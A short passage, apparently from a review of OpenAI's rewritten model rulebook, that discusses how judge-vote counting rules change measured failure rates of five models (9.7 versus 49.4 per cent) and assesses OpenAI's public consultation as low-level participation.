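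The results depended heavily on how the researchers counted the judges' votes. In the cases where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models fell short 9.7 per cent of the time if a majority of judges had to object to an answer, and 49.4 per cent of the time if one objection was enough. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to miss a violation or to report a false one, so a reviewer should publish both figures and ask OpenAI which reading it intended.

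*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version and has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, this consultation is level 1 at most, since OpenAI decides what to do with the replies. A reviewer could make the consultation more demanding by publishing the most common objections and asking OpenAI to answer each one by a fixed date.
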